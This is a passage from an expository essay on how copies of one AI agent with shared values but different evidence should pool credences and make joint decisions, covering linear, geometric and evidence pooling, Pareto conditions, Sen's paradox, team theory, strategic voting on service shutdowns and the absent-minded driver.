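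If he has a coin or other chance device, he can use it to choose with those probabilities. Khan points out that this mixed act is the only one he would not want to change after learning he had chosen it, and that it is also his equilibrium strategy in a game against Death. In her asymmetric case, where Death is right 99% of the time, the scores balance when the chance of fleeing is about 45%, although she gives 47.4%.

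If the traveller has no way to randomize, he may go to either city, since both score the same. But once he settles on one, the other looks better, so he can act only if he stops deliberating at the balance point and doesn't start again.

Dicing with Death shows the drawback more clearly. At the balance point each city scores 500 and the coin scores 499, so the traveller declines the coin. If he then picks a city in a way Death can predict, he almost certainly dies, while half of those who pay for the toss survive. A causalist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the travellers who paid were in a better situation to begin with, because Death could not foresee where they would go.

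Deliberational CDT handles dominated options better than a tournament does. If every self prefers B to A, then B scores higher whatever the weights, so deliberation removes any inclination to choose A. It also handles Brother in Babylon, because going to Babylon always scores −500. The traveller's credence that he will go there therefore falls to zero, and the Babylon self loses its influence.

It still gives up Self-Sovereignty. In the three-self cycle, the only balance point gives each box a credence of 1/3, and all three boxes score 1. Depending on how the agent adjusts its credences, it may circle this point without reaching it. If the C-self comes to share the A-self's view, the agent becomes certain that it will take C, and A then scores 1 and B scores 0. A now ranks above B, even though neither the A-self nor the B-self has changed its mind.

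The initial forecast can still decide the outcome. Amelia's two envelopes score the same when her credence that she will take *a* is 2/3, but this balance is unstable. If she starts 80% sure that she will take *a*, deliberation makes her certain of it and she gets $1. If she starts 60% sure, she ends up taking *b* and gets $2.

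## How should copies with different credences reach one choice?

The company's two copies can talk to each other, so they can merge their credences into one group credence and choose the option with the highest expected utility under it. If copies share values, the Pareto condition permits only one way to merge their credences, a weighted average, and in some cases that average gives the wrong answer.

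### From unanimity to averaging

*Linear pooling* sets the group's credence in each event to a weighted average of the copies' credences, with the same weights for every event. The company's copies have credences of 0.1 and 0.5 that there is a fault, so with equal weights the group's credence is 0.3. This is above the break-even point of 0.25, so the company should hold the change back.

Averaging the copies' expected utilities for shipping, 6 and −10, gives −2 and the same decision. So under linear pooling, the company gets the same result whether it merges the credences first or lets each copy score the options and then merges the scores. The decision does depend on the weights, and changes to shipping if Copy 1's weight is above 0.625.

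The argument for linear pooling resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's people agree about all the probabilities and differ only in what they want. If society maximises expected utility and is indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility function must be a linear combination of theirs. Copies with shared values are the mirror image, since they agree about utilities and differ in their credences. For them, the Pareto condition leads to linear pooling on three assumptions:

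- all the copies have the same utility function
- the group ranks options by expected utility, using that utility function and some credences of its own
- the options include bets on every event, at any stakes.

It isn't enough for each group credence to lie somewhere between the copies' credences. Suppose that the next outage will start in the database, in the network or elsewhere, and that the credences are:

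| | Database | Network | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Copy 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Group | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The group takes its probability for the database from Copy 1 (0.2) and its probability for the network from Copy 2 (0.4). Suppose a contract pays 1 if the outage starts in the database, costs 1 if it starts in the network, and pays a further 0.1 in any case. Each copy thinks the database and the network are equally likely, so each values the contract at 0.1 and would sign. The group values it at 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1 and refuses, which violates even the weaker Pareto condition.

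The general proof finds such a contract whenever the group's credences are not a weighted average of the copies':

1. Treat each copy's credences as a point, with one coordinate for each possible state of the world. The weighted averages of these points fill a convex shape, which is a line segment for two copies and at most a triangle for three.
2. If the group's point is outside this shape, a flat surface separates the two. In other words, we can find a number d_s for each state s and a threshold c such that Σ p_i(s) × d_s is above c for every copy i, while the same sum with the group's credences is below c.
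3. Offer an option that has utility d_s − c in each state s, against an alternative that always has utility 0. Credences add up to 1, so every copy values the option above 0 and the group values it below 0.
4. Every copy then prefers the option and the group rejects it. To satisfy the weaker Pareto condition, the group's point must therefore lie inside the shape.

The weaker condition allows one copy to have all the weight, which the stronger condition rules out by requiring every copy's weight to be positive. Neither condition determines the exact weights.

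*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) uses a similar geometric argument for groups that merge in stages. If a merged group must keep every preference its two subgroups share, its view is a weighted average of theirs. If the individual views also don't all lie on one line, and every subgroup's view gets some weight, each individual has a weight that doesn't depend on who else is in the group. A company with ten copies could then merge their views in any order and get the same result.

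### What shared values remove

For people who differ in both credences and utilities, the Pareto condition is much harder to satisfy. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) showed that such groups can't in general both maximise expected utility and respect unanimity unless one member dictates. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin states his version informally, saying that under the weaker Pareto condition either the group's credences or its utilities must be those of a single member, and that under the stronger condition no group preference is possible.

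An example from Gilboa and colleagues shows the problem. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back out. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to calling it off. If each is 85% sure that he will win, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight. But if we average their utilities, the result is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whichever man dies, so the group should call off the duel whatever its credences are.

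Averaging both credences and utilities also counts each man's credences paired with the other's utilities, a combination neither man accepts. Each such pairing gives the duel a value of 0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.1. The group's −2 is the average of the men's own two values of 0.1 and these two values of −4.1. The men's unanimity restricts only their own values, so it can't ensure that the group agrees with them.

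If two agents have the same utility function, combining one's credences with the other's utilities gives the first agent's own expected utility. The mixed terms therefore disappear, and the group's expected utility is an average of its members' expected utilities, so shared values remove the impossibility. Gilboa and colleagues also say that the Pareto condition appears more convincing when people have identical tastes.

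### Two bets on which the copies agree

A unanimous choice can be unreliable even when the copies have identical tastes, because they may have different evidence. Suppose a bet costs 90 cents and pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Both copies start with a credence of 0.5 in rain. Copy 1 reads satellite data, Copy 2 reads a barometer log, and each reaches a credence of 0.8. Each therefore values the bet at 80 cents and declines it. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their credences, which is also 0.8, so the group declines too.

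Combining the evidence itself is easier with *odds*, which are a credence divided by one minus that credence. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 is 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if it will rain than if it won't. Each copy's evidence has multiplied its odds by 4. If the satellite data and the barometer log are independent, both given that it will rain and given that it won't, an agent that had read both would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94, so it should take the bet.

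Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes the same pattern among voters with weak private signals. None would support a project based on their own information alone, but all would support it after pooling what they knew.

Copies can also unanimously accept a bet that their combined evidence doesn't support. For example, the Reds and the Blues are playing in separate, unrelated matches, and a bet that costs 60 cents pays $1 if exactly one of the two teams wins. Both copies start with a credence of 0.5 in each win. After reading different scouting reports, Copy 1 has credence 0.9 that the Reds will win and 0.1 that the Blues will. Copy 2 has the opposite credences. Each copy's credence that exactly one team will win is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so both want the bet. But for each team, the copies' evidence is equally strong in opposite directions, multiplying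 the odds of a win by 9 for one copy and by 1/9 for the other. An agent that had read all the reports would have credence 0.5 in each win and 0.5 in exactly one win, so it should decline the bet.

Mongin gives a more extreme case. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each person separately how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn black thinks an even total is likely, because the other ball is probably black too. Someone who has drawn white gives it a probability of only 0.1. If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both have drawn white. The total is then two, so the observer should be certain that it is even, although the average of the answers is 0.1.

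### Weaker Pareto conditions

Mongin calls a unanimous preference *spurious* when people share it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a small, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to its modern neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. Others want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. All of them want the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives a neutral observer no reason to support building it.

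Copies with shared values agree about which outcomes are good, but they can still have conflicting reasons, as in the two-match bet, where they disagree about which team will win. In the rain bet their reasons don't conflict, because both have the same utilities and the same credence in rain. So a condition that excludes spurious unanimity isn't enough to protect copies from mistakes.

Gilboa and colleagues' *restricted Pareto condition* applies only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome under both options. If everyone is then indifferent between the options, society must be too. This excludes the duel, since each man expects to win. But the condition still leads to linear pooling if people's credences can be divided as finely as we like. Suppose everybody gives an event a probability of 0.5. They are then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the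 same prize if it doesn't. Society must also be indifferent, so its credence must be 0.5. From this, Gilboa and colleagues prove that society's credence in every event is a linear combination of individual credences, with coefficients that add up to 1.

Both bets satisfy the restriction. Each copy gives the rain bet a 0.8 chance of paying and the two-match bet a 0.82 chance, and their disagreement about the teams doesn't affect the second figure. So the restricted condition, like the full Pareto condition, requires the group to use 0.8 and 0.82.

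Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction. They count a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify the choice for everyone, even if nobody holds that belief. This excludes a bet between Ann, who thinks oil will probably cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill, who thinks it probably won't. No single belief could make both of them want the bet. However, copies with shared values always pass the test, because if they all prefer an option, any one copy's credences would justify the choice for the rest.

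The restricted condition fails most clearly when each copy can rule something out. Suppose an outage has one of four causes, A, B, C or D, with prior credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Copy 1 rules out C and D, and Copy 2 rules out B and D. Each now has credence 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 in A, so neither would bet on A at even odds, even though together they have ruled out every other cause. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call a case with this structure "complementary ignorance". They add that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition would already know enough to pool this information. Here, each copy's zero credences show which causes it has ruled out.

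Pivato and Tchouante avoid the problem by applying a Pareto condition only to events whose probability hardly depends on what anyone has learned, such as the result of a roulette wheel. Their condition determines how to combine people's utilities but doesn't restrict the group's credences. They regard combining utilities as an ethical problem and combining credences as an epistemic one. Copies already share values, so they face only the epistemic problem, and a unanimous vote among them matters for what it indicates about the evidence.

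### Ranges of credences

Some researchers have recently studied when groups can keep the Pareto condition if their members can't settle on exact credences. In their models, an agent may have a range of credences, and it judges one option at least as good as another only if the option is at least as good under every credence in the range.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, also lets agents find some credences in the range more plausible than others. A planner who follows the Pareto condition must then ignore somebody unless there is a set of credences that everyone considers most plausible. This holds even if the credences people find most plausible differ only slightly. But the theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. Copies with shared values never satisfy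 this assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out giving each copy some weight.

Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) contains a result that applies to copies. Their condition is that if everyone ranks the possible outcomes of A and B the same way, and nobody judges A to be at least as good as B, the group shouldn't either. In their example, a reform is worth 30 in one state and −70 in another, while the status quo is worth 0, so the reform is worth adopting if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann's credences in the good state range from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, since both ranges include credences below 0.7. If the group adopted Ann's most optimistic credence, 0.8, it would endorse a reform that neither endorses. To satisfy the condition in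 every such choice, the group's range of credences must include some credence between 0.3 and 0.6.

The condition stops a group from ignoring its members' doubts and so becoming more confident than they are. It doesn't help with the rain bet. Kurata and Nakamura describe an earlier result that a Pareto condition restricted to shared tastes keeps the group's credences within the range averaging can produce. If both copies have a credence of exactly 0.8, averaging can't produce 0.94.

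### Linear, geometric and evidence pooling

*Geometric pooling* multiplies credences instead of adding them. The group's credence in a state s is proportional to

p_1(s)^w_1 × p_2(s)^w_2,

with weights that add up to 1, and we then rescale the results so that they also add up to 1. For a single event, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the copies' odds.

*Evidence pooling* takes one prior that all the copies share and updates it on everything they have separately learned. If their pieces of evidence are independent given the state, the group's credence in s is proportional to

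p(s) × [p_1(s)/p(s)] × [p_2(s)/p(s)],

where p is the shared prior. Each ratio isolates what one copy has learned, so the prior counts only once. In terms of odds, we multiply the two copies' odds together and divide by the prior odds.

In the two-match bet, with equal weights, the three methods give:

| Result | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Linear | Geometric | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams win | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
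| Only the Reds win | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the Blues win | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither wins | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Linear pooling gives each team a 0.5 chance of winning but only a 0.09 chance that both win, which would be 0.25 if the matches were independent. The group therefore treats the matches as connected, although both copies think they are unrelated. Nehring notes that geometric pooling, which he calls logarithmic, preserves this kind of independence, unlike linear pooling. But geometric pooling can change credences on which the copies agree, such as their 0.82 that exactly one team will win, while linear pooling preserves them all. According to Nehring, neither method has become dominant.

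The methods also lead to different decisions:

| Method | Rain bet, cost $0.90 | Two-match bet, cost $0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.80, decline | 0.82, accept |
| Geometric pooling | 0.80, decline | 0.50, decline |
| Evidence pooling | 0.94, accept | 0.50, decline |

Only linear pooling follows the copies' unanimous preferences in both cases, and only evidence pooling gives the best decision in both. Geometric pooling misses the best decision in the rain bet because it averages the strength of the copies' evidence instead of adding it up, but it gives the best decision in the outage. There, Copy 1 gives C no credence and Copy 2 gives B none, so multiplying their credences eliminates both and leaves A. Linear pooling leaves A at 0.25 and gives B and C 0.375 each. Whether one copy's zero should eliminate a state depends on why the copy's credence is zero, since a careless zero would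 eliminate a state that the others have good evidence for.

Linear pooling is the right method when only one copy's evidence is reliable and we don't know which. Suppose the company learns that somebody made up one of the two sets of scouting reports, and thinks each set is equally likely to be fake. It should then give equal weight to each copy's view of the matches. Exactly one team will probably win whichever reports are real, so 0.82 is the correct credence and the company should take the bet.

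Evidence pooling needs more information than the other two methods, including the credence the copies started from. In the payment case, suppose that the test results and the outage log are independent given whether the change has a fault. Copy 1's odds of a fault are 1 to 9 and Copy 2's are 1 to 1. If both started from a credence of 0.5, Copy 2 has learned nothing from the log, so the pooled credence is Copy 1's 0.1 and the company should ship. If both started from 0.2, the clean tests multiplied the odds by 4/9 and the log multiplied them by 4. The pooled odds are then 4 to 9, a credence of about 0.31, and the company should hold back. A method that uses only the copies' current credences can't give both answers, because those credences are the same in both cases.

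Another difference is that the result of linear pooling can depend on whether we pool before or after new evidence arrives. This matters more for later versions than for copies.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Copies can often work out each other's evidence from the credences they announce. When Copy 1 hears that Copy 2 has moved from a prior of 0.5 in rain to 0.8, it can infer that Copy 2's evidence multiplied the odds of rain by 4. Copy 1 then raises its own credence to 0.94, and Copy 2 can do the same. In Mongin's urn, two people who hear each other answer 0.1 will both realise that the total is even.

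Robert Aumann proved in 1976, as Mongin summarises, that if two agents have the same prior and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

If two copies share a prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Let M be the set of possibilities that remain open given everything that is common knowledge. Copy 1's private evidence places it in one part of M, and other evidence would have placed it in another. If it is common knowledge that Copy 1's credence in the event is 0.7, its credence must be 0.7 in every part. The prior probability of the event given M is an average over the parts, so it is also 0.7. By the same argument, Copy 2's credence must equal this prior probability, so it is 0.7 too.

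The theorem doesn't guarantee that the copies will agree on the credence that their combined evidence supports. Suppose that half the balls in Mongin's urn are white. Whatever colour a person draws, their credence in an even total is 0.5. Both people announce 0.5, learn nothing from each other and continue to agree, though they could settle the question by comparing the balls. Repeated announcements can also take a long time to reveal the evidence. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds, someone could construct a case in which a unanimous credence still misleads. Copies are therefore safer sharing what they have read than sharing only their conclusions.

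### Common origin and a common prior

Aumann's theorem is hard to apply to people because it isn't clear that they have the same prior. Nehring describes a "pluralist" position that rational people may start from different priors, so they can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Pivato and Tchouante treat reasonable differences in belief as central to the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

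Copies of one agent have a much better claim to a common prior. Before they read anything different, they had the same parameters and training, and so the same dispositions to judge evidence. Their credences at that point can serve as the prior, and any differences since then come from what each copy has read. They also have good reason to trust each other's updating, since each would have reacted the same way to the same material.

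This claim has limits. Many AI models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can read the same file and give different answers. That difference contains no information about the world, but copies pooling their evidence would wrongly count it as evidence. A model's stated credences may also be inconsistent with any single prior. A common prior can also be bad, and copies that share a mistaken assumption from training will keep it however thoroughly they pool their evidence, just as their errors may be correlated when they vote.

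If a group's members still disagree after exchanging everything they know, averaging their credences can lead the group to a choice that every member would reject. Nehring considers two partners and an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen. One partner's credences in the events are 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.1 and 0.9. Each gives success a probability of 0.09 and would decline. If the group averages their credences in each event separately, it gets 0.5 for each event and 0.25 for success, so it should invest.

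Nehring thinks the partners' agreement has a strong claim to prevail if they are investing their own money. They may have different priors, and even if one of them has reasoned badly, people arguably have a right to make mistakes with their own interests. He finds the case for following their agreement much weaker if they are trustees investing for a child, because their opinions are then only information for the group to use, and trustees have no right to make mistakes at the child's expense. The company's copies are more like trustees, because they look after a service for somebody else. Their disagreements are also harder to justify by appealing to different priors, because the copies have a common origin.

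### Counting shared evidence once

Multiplying the copies' odds assumes that they have learned different things. If two copies both reached a credence of 0.8 in rain by reading the same forecast, an agent that had seen all their evidence would also be at 0.8. Multiplying their odds would count the forecast twice and give 0.94. With ten such copies, each at odds of 4 to 1, it would give odds of more than a million to one.

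The remedy is to treat the shared evidence as part of the prior. First update the prior on whatever all the copies have read, and then multiply by a factor for each copy's private evidence. In every row of this table, each copy has odds of 4 to 1 and declines the rain bet:

| Factor from shared evidence | Factor from each copy's private evidence | Pooled odds | Pooled credence | Rain bet at $0.90 |
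|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | Accept |
| 2 | 2 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | Decline |
| 4 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Decline |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Decline |

A moderate overlap is enough to reverse the decision. In the last row, both copies have read a strong forecast of rain, and each has separately found a reason to doubt it. Together the two reasons cancel out the forecast, but neither copy alone knows that the case for rain is so weak.

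Double counting is harder to notice when copies pass on conclusions. Suppose Copy 1 reports its credence to Copy 2, which updates on it and reports to Copy 3. If Copy 3 has also heard from Copy 1 directly, it will count Copy 1's evidence twice unless it knows where Copy 2's confidence came from. Copies can avoid this by giving each document an identifier and sending the identifiers along with their conclusions. Copy 3 can then combine the lists and count each document once.

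They can do something similar when a document is confidential. If the outage log holds a client's data, Copy 2 can withhold the log and report only that the log multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. Copy 1 can then combine this with its own factor of 4/9 and the shared prior. But this works only if the tests and the log are independent given whether there is a fault. If an engineer wrote the tests in response to the outages in the log, clean results may be more reassuring than Copy 1 realises. Somebody then has to look at the tests and the log together.

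## When should a copy decide for itself?

Copies can't always pool what they know, because an alarm may leave no time to confer or a client's data may have to stay with one copy. The company may therefore want to leave some decisions to a single copy. Self-Sovereignty, which leaves the comparison of two options to the selves who would choose them, doesn't carry over to copies as a way to protect such decisions, because copies aren't tied to particular options. Copy 1 recommends shipping today, but it may recommend holding once it has read the outage log, and then no copy would recommend shipping.

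The closest condition for copies gives each copy the final decision on some matter. Economists have studied such rights among people, where they also conflict with the Pareto condition.

### Sen's paradox without a difference in values

Majority rule is often criticised as illiberal, because a majority could decide what colour you paint your own walls. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered a very modest protection against this, in which at least two people each decide how the group ranks at least one pair of options. Sen proved that no rule can grant even these rights, satisfy the weaker Pareto condition, handle every possible set of preferences and always leave a best option.

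His example has a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd reader to it. The lewd reader most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. The paradox doesn't depend on the two men wanting different things.

Suppose an alarm reports an intruder in the part of the payment software that handles cards. The alarm may be false. Two copies with the same utilities must choose among three options:

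| Option | State 1: false alarm | State 2: real intruder |
|---|---|---|
| a: stop card payments | 1 | 2 |
| b: stop the whole service | 0 | 1 |
| c: keep everything running | 2 | 0 |

Copy 1 looks after card payments, so the company lets it make the final decision on whether to stop them or keep everything running (a against c). Copy 2 looks after the service as a whole and makes the final decision on whether to stop the service or keep everything running (b against c). Copy 1 is sure the alarm is false, and Copy 2 is sure it is real.

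1. Copy 1 values c at 2 and a at 1, so by its right c ranks above a.
2. Copy 2 values b at 1 and c at 0, so by its right b ranks above c.
3. Both copies value a above b by 1, so by the Pareto condition a ranks above b.

Together, these put a above b, b above c, and c above a. So whatever the company does, it either overrides a copy on a matter it had promised to let that copy decide, or picks an option when both copies prefer another. The copies have the same rankings as the prude and the lewd reader, although the copies disagree only about whether there is an intruder.

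The cycle can arise without the copies being certain of incompatible things, which they could not be if they had updated correctly from the same prior. If p is a copy's credence that the alarm is false, it values a at 2 − p, b at 1 − p and c at 2p, so it prefers c to a when p is above 2/3, and b to c when p is below 1/3. The cycle therefore appears whenever Copy 1's credence is above 2/3 and Copy 2's is below 1/3, which is an ordinary sort of disagreement.

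Deleting b first, since a is better in both states, would remove the cycle but leave the decision to Copy 1, because only its right would still apply. The company would then keep everything running, even if Copy 1's evidence were no better than Copy 2's. Suppose the copies' credences in a false alarm are 0.8 and 0.2, and they reached them from a prior of 0.5 on independent and equally strong evidence. Pooling that evidence gives a credence of 0.5, at which a is worth 1.5 and c only 1.

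Here the rights should give way. The copies agree that a is better than b because it is better whether or not there is an intruder, so no further evidence could undermine their agreement. Both rights also depend on the same disputed fact, so the company has in effect assigned one question to two copies.

### When the experts should overrule everyone

Sen's reason for granting rights was that some matters are a person's own business. Copies with shared values have no such private matters. A better reason to let a copy decide a matter is that it knows more about it than the others do. However, Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that, under plausible conditions, giving two or more expert members of a group the right to settle particular claims conflicts with the principle that the group should accept whatever all its members accept.

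The payment copies can illustrate this. Copy 1 has read the proposed change and is the company's expert on what is in it. Copy 2 has read the log and is the expert on what causes outages. Each has to guess about the other's subject:

| Claim | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Following the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change alters the refund code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any alteration to the refund code causes an outage | No | Yes | Yes |
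| The change will cause an outage | No | No | Yes |

Each copy's answers are consistent. The first two claims entail the third, so a company that follows its experts must expect an outage, even though both copies told it not to expect one.

This time the copies' unanimous view should not prevail. If the experts are right on their own subjects, each copy rejects the third claim only because it has guessed wrong about something the other has read. Both copies likewise declined the rain bet, which an agent with all their evidence would have accepted. So neither rights nor unanimity should always prevail among copies. The choice between them depends on why the copies agree and on whether a copy with the last word knows more about the question.

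### Authority as part of the best plan

*Team theory* starts from that question. A team, in this sense, is a group of decision-makers who want the same thing but have different information. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* studies how to obtain information and distribute it among the members to best serve their common interests. The team compares *policies*, plans fixed in advance that specify what each member should do on each possible observation, and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. Members have no inherent right to decide anything, so a member has the final say on a matter only if the best policy assigns it that role.

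Suppose the two copies watch for faults in the running service. The prior probability of a fault is 0.5. Each copy gets a signal, either an alarm or silence, which is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a fault. The signals are independent given the true state. The loss is 3 for leaving a faulty service running (a missed fault), 1 for shutting down a sound one (a false alarm), and 0 for a correct decision. Shutting down is therefore better when the probability of a fault is above 0.25.

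With two alarms, the odds of a fault are 16 to 1. One alarm and one silence cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5, and two silences reduce it to 1/17, or about 0.06. An agent that saw both signals would shut the service down unless both were silent. The copies can achieve the same result without exchanging a word if each has the power to shut the service down and uses it whenever its own alarm sounds:

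| Rule | Missed faults | Unneeded shutdowns | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy can shut down | 2% | 18% | 0.24 |
| Copy 1 decides alone | 10% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Always shut down | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both copies must agree | 18% | 2% | 0.56 |

Requiring agreement sounds cautious, but here it costs more than switching the service off without looking at any signals.

Under the best rule, either copy can shut the service down on its own, but keeping it running requires both. A copy that receives no alarm has a credence of 0.2 in a fault and would prefer to keep the service running, but the other copy can overrule it. It has no reason to object, because it would have approved the rule before seeing any signal and would also approve the shutdown if it learned of the other copy's alarm.

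Whether a copy should be able to shut down the service alone depends on the costs and on how many other copies are watching. With two copies, a single alarm leaves the probability of a fault at 0.5, so if an unneeded shutdown cost more than a missed fault, the company should require both to agree. If any one of ten copies could shut down the service, they would shut down a sound one 89% of the time. The expected cost would be about 0.45, worse than with two copies, even though the ten have far more information between them. One alarm doesn't justify a shutdown when the nine other copies are silent. The best rule for ten copies at the original costs is to shut down if at least five alarms sound, which costs about 0.03.

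### Why a copy might vote against its own evidence

Suppose the company nevertheless requires votes from both copies before a shutdown, and Copy 2 votes by its signal. Copy 1 should then vote to shut down even when its own alarm is silent, although that silence, taken alone, is a reason to keep running. Its vote changes the result only when Copy 2 votes to shut down, which means Copy 2's alarm has sounded. The two signals then cancel out, the probability of a fault is 0.5, and a shutdown is the better choice. If Copy 1 always votes to shut down, the result depends only on Copy 2's signal, and the expected cost falls from 0.56, when both copies vote by their signals, to 0.40.

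Copy 1 should consider what would be true if its vote were *pivotal*, the term in voting theory for a vote that changes the result. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, distinguish *informative* voting, which follows the voter's private signal, from *sincere* voting, which follows what the voter would prefer based on that signal alone. For the shutdown copies, the two are the same. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that even when all voters want the same result, sincere voting by everyone is not always a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of voting plans in which no voter can do better by changing only its own.

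Majority rule has the same problem if one kind of error is more common in the signals than the other. Suppose three copies use a sensitive detector, which goes off in 90% of faulty cases but also in 40% of fault-free ones. The prior probability of a fault is 0.5, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A copy that hears an alarm has odds of 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of a fault. Its vote decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other two hears an alarm. That split has a probability of 0.18 if there is a fault and 0.48 if there isn't, because a real fault would probably have set off both. Multiplying 2.25 by 0.18/0.48 gives odds of about 0.84 to 1, so the copy should vote that there is no fault. With eleven copies, a five–five split among the other ten would lower the odds to about 1 to 60.

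The problem here is majority rule, which sets too low a threshold because false alarms are so common. With three copies, requiring all three to raise the alarm leads to the wrong decision 17% of the time, compared with 19% when a majority is enough. With eleven copies, the best threshold is eight. Once the company uses the right threshold, a copy whose vote is pivotal does best to follow its own signal. Laslier and Weibull prove that this holds generally if the voters' preferences and priors are similar enough, as they are for copies with shared values and a common prior.

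They also find that in large committees, the best threshold depends only on how accurate the signals are. With the sensitive detector, it is about 69% of the votes. Treating missed faults as three times as bad would lower it by less than one vote, regardless of the number of copies.

Strategic voting doesn't have to make things worse, either. The economist Andrew McLennan pointed out in 1998 that if voters share values, the set of voting plans that is best for the group is also an equilibrium. Since all voters receive the same payoff, if one could do better by changing its plan, the group would do better too, and the original plans would not have been the best. So some equilibrium works at least as well as sincere voting.

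This outcome is hard to reach. If both shutdown copies reason as Copy 1 did, both always vote to shut down, so no copy uses its signal and the cost is 0.50. In some other equilibria, votes also carry no information. For example, if ten of eleven copies always vote to keep running, the eleventh can't change a majority decision and has no reason to vote one way or the other.

One remedy is a straw vote, in which each copy announces which way its signal points and all the copies then vote after seeing the total. Laslier and Weibull show that sufficiently similar voters have no incentive to misreport in the straw vote if they expect the others to report truthfully, although uninformative equilibria remain possible. They also show that a majority rule with a small random element can make informative voting the only equilibrium. The extreme version follows one ballot picked at random, so a ballot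 matters only if it is picked, and voting sincerely is always best. But this rule ignores every other signal, and for the shutdown copies the resulting loss would be 0.40.

More simply, a company that writes its copies' instructions can tell them to report their signals honestly and then apply the best threshold itself. If the company has already chosen a good threshold, a copy that adjusts its report to correct for a bad one would only mislead the company.

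### Copies that can't tell which they are

If the company requires both copies to agree to a shutdown, the best arrangement is for one copy always to vote for it and the other to follow its own signal. This only works if the copies know which is which. Without names or numbers, two copies running the same program must follow the same plan. The best such plan is for each copy to vote for a shutdown whenever its signal is an alarm, and with probability 8/13 when its signal is silent. This raises the cost from 0.40 to 0.46. The randomness helps because it lets copies with identical instructions sometimes act differently.

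The best-known problem of this kind, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *absent-minded driver*, has a single agent. A driver is going home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

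He can't plan to take the second exit, because he won't know when he is there. If his plan is to turn off whenever he sees an exit, he gets 0, and if it is never to turn off, he gets 1. But suppose he continues past each exit with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. By randomising, he does better than either definite plan allows.

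Then he reaches an exit and thinks again. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he might reasonably give a credence of 0.6 to being at the first. If he is at the first, continuing with probability q from now on is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The weighted average is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q),

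which is highest at q = 1/3. He now wants to turn off much more often than he had planned. If he reasons this way at every exit, his expected utility is only 1. Changing q also changes how likely he is to be at the first exit, and if he keeps adjusting his credence to match, he settles at q = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

According to Battigalli (1997), one of Piccione and Rubinstein's main points is that the best plan made in advance need not be consistent over time, even though the agent's preferences over outcomes never change. The driver's earlier and later selves share values in the sense that matters for copies, yet his later reasoning still leads him to abandon the best plan.

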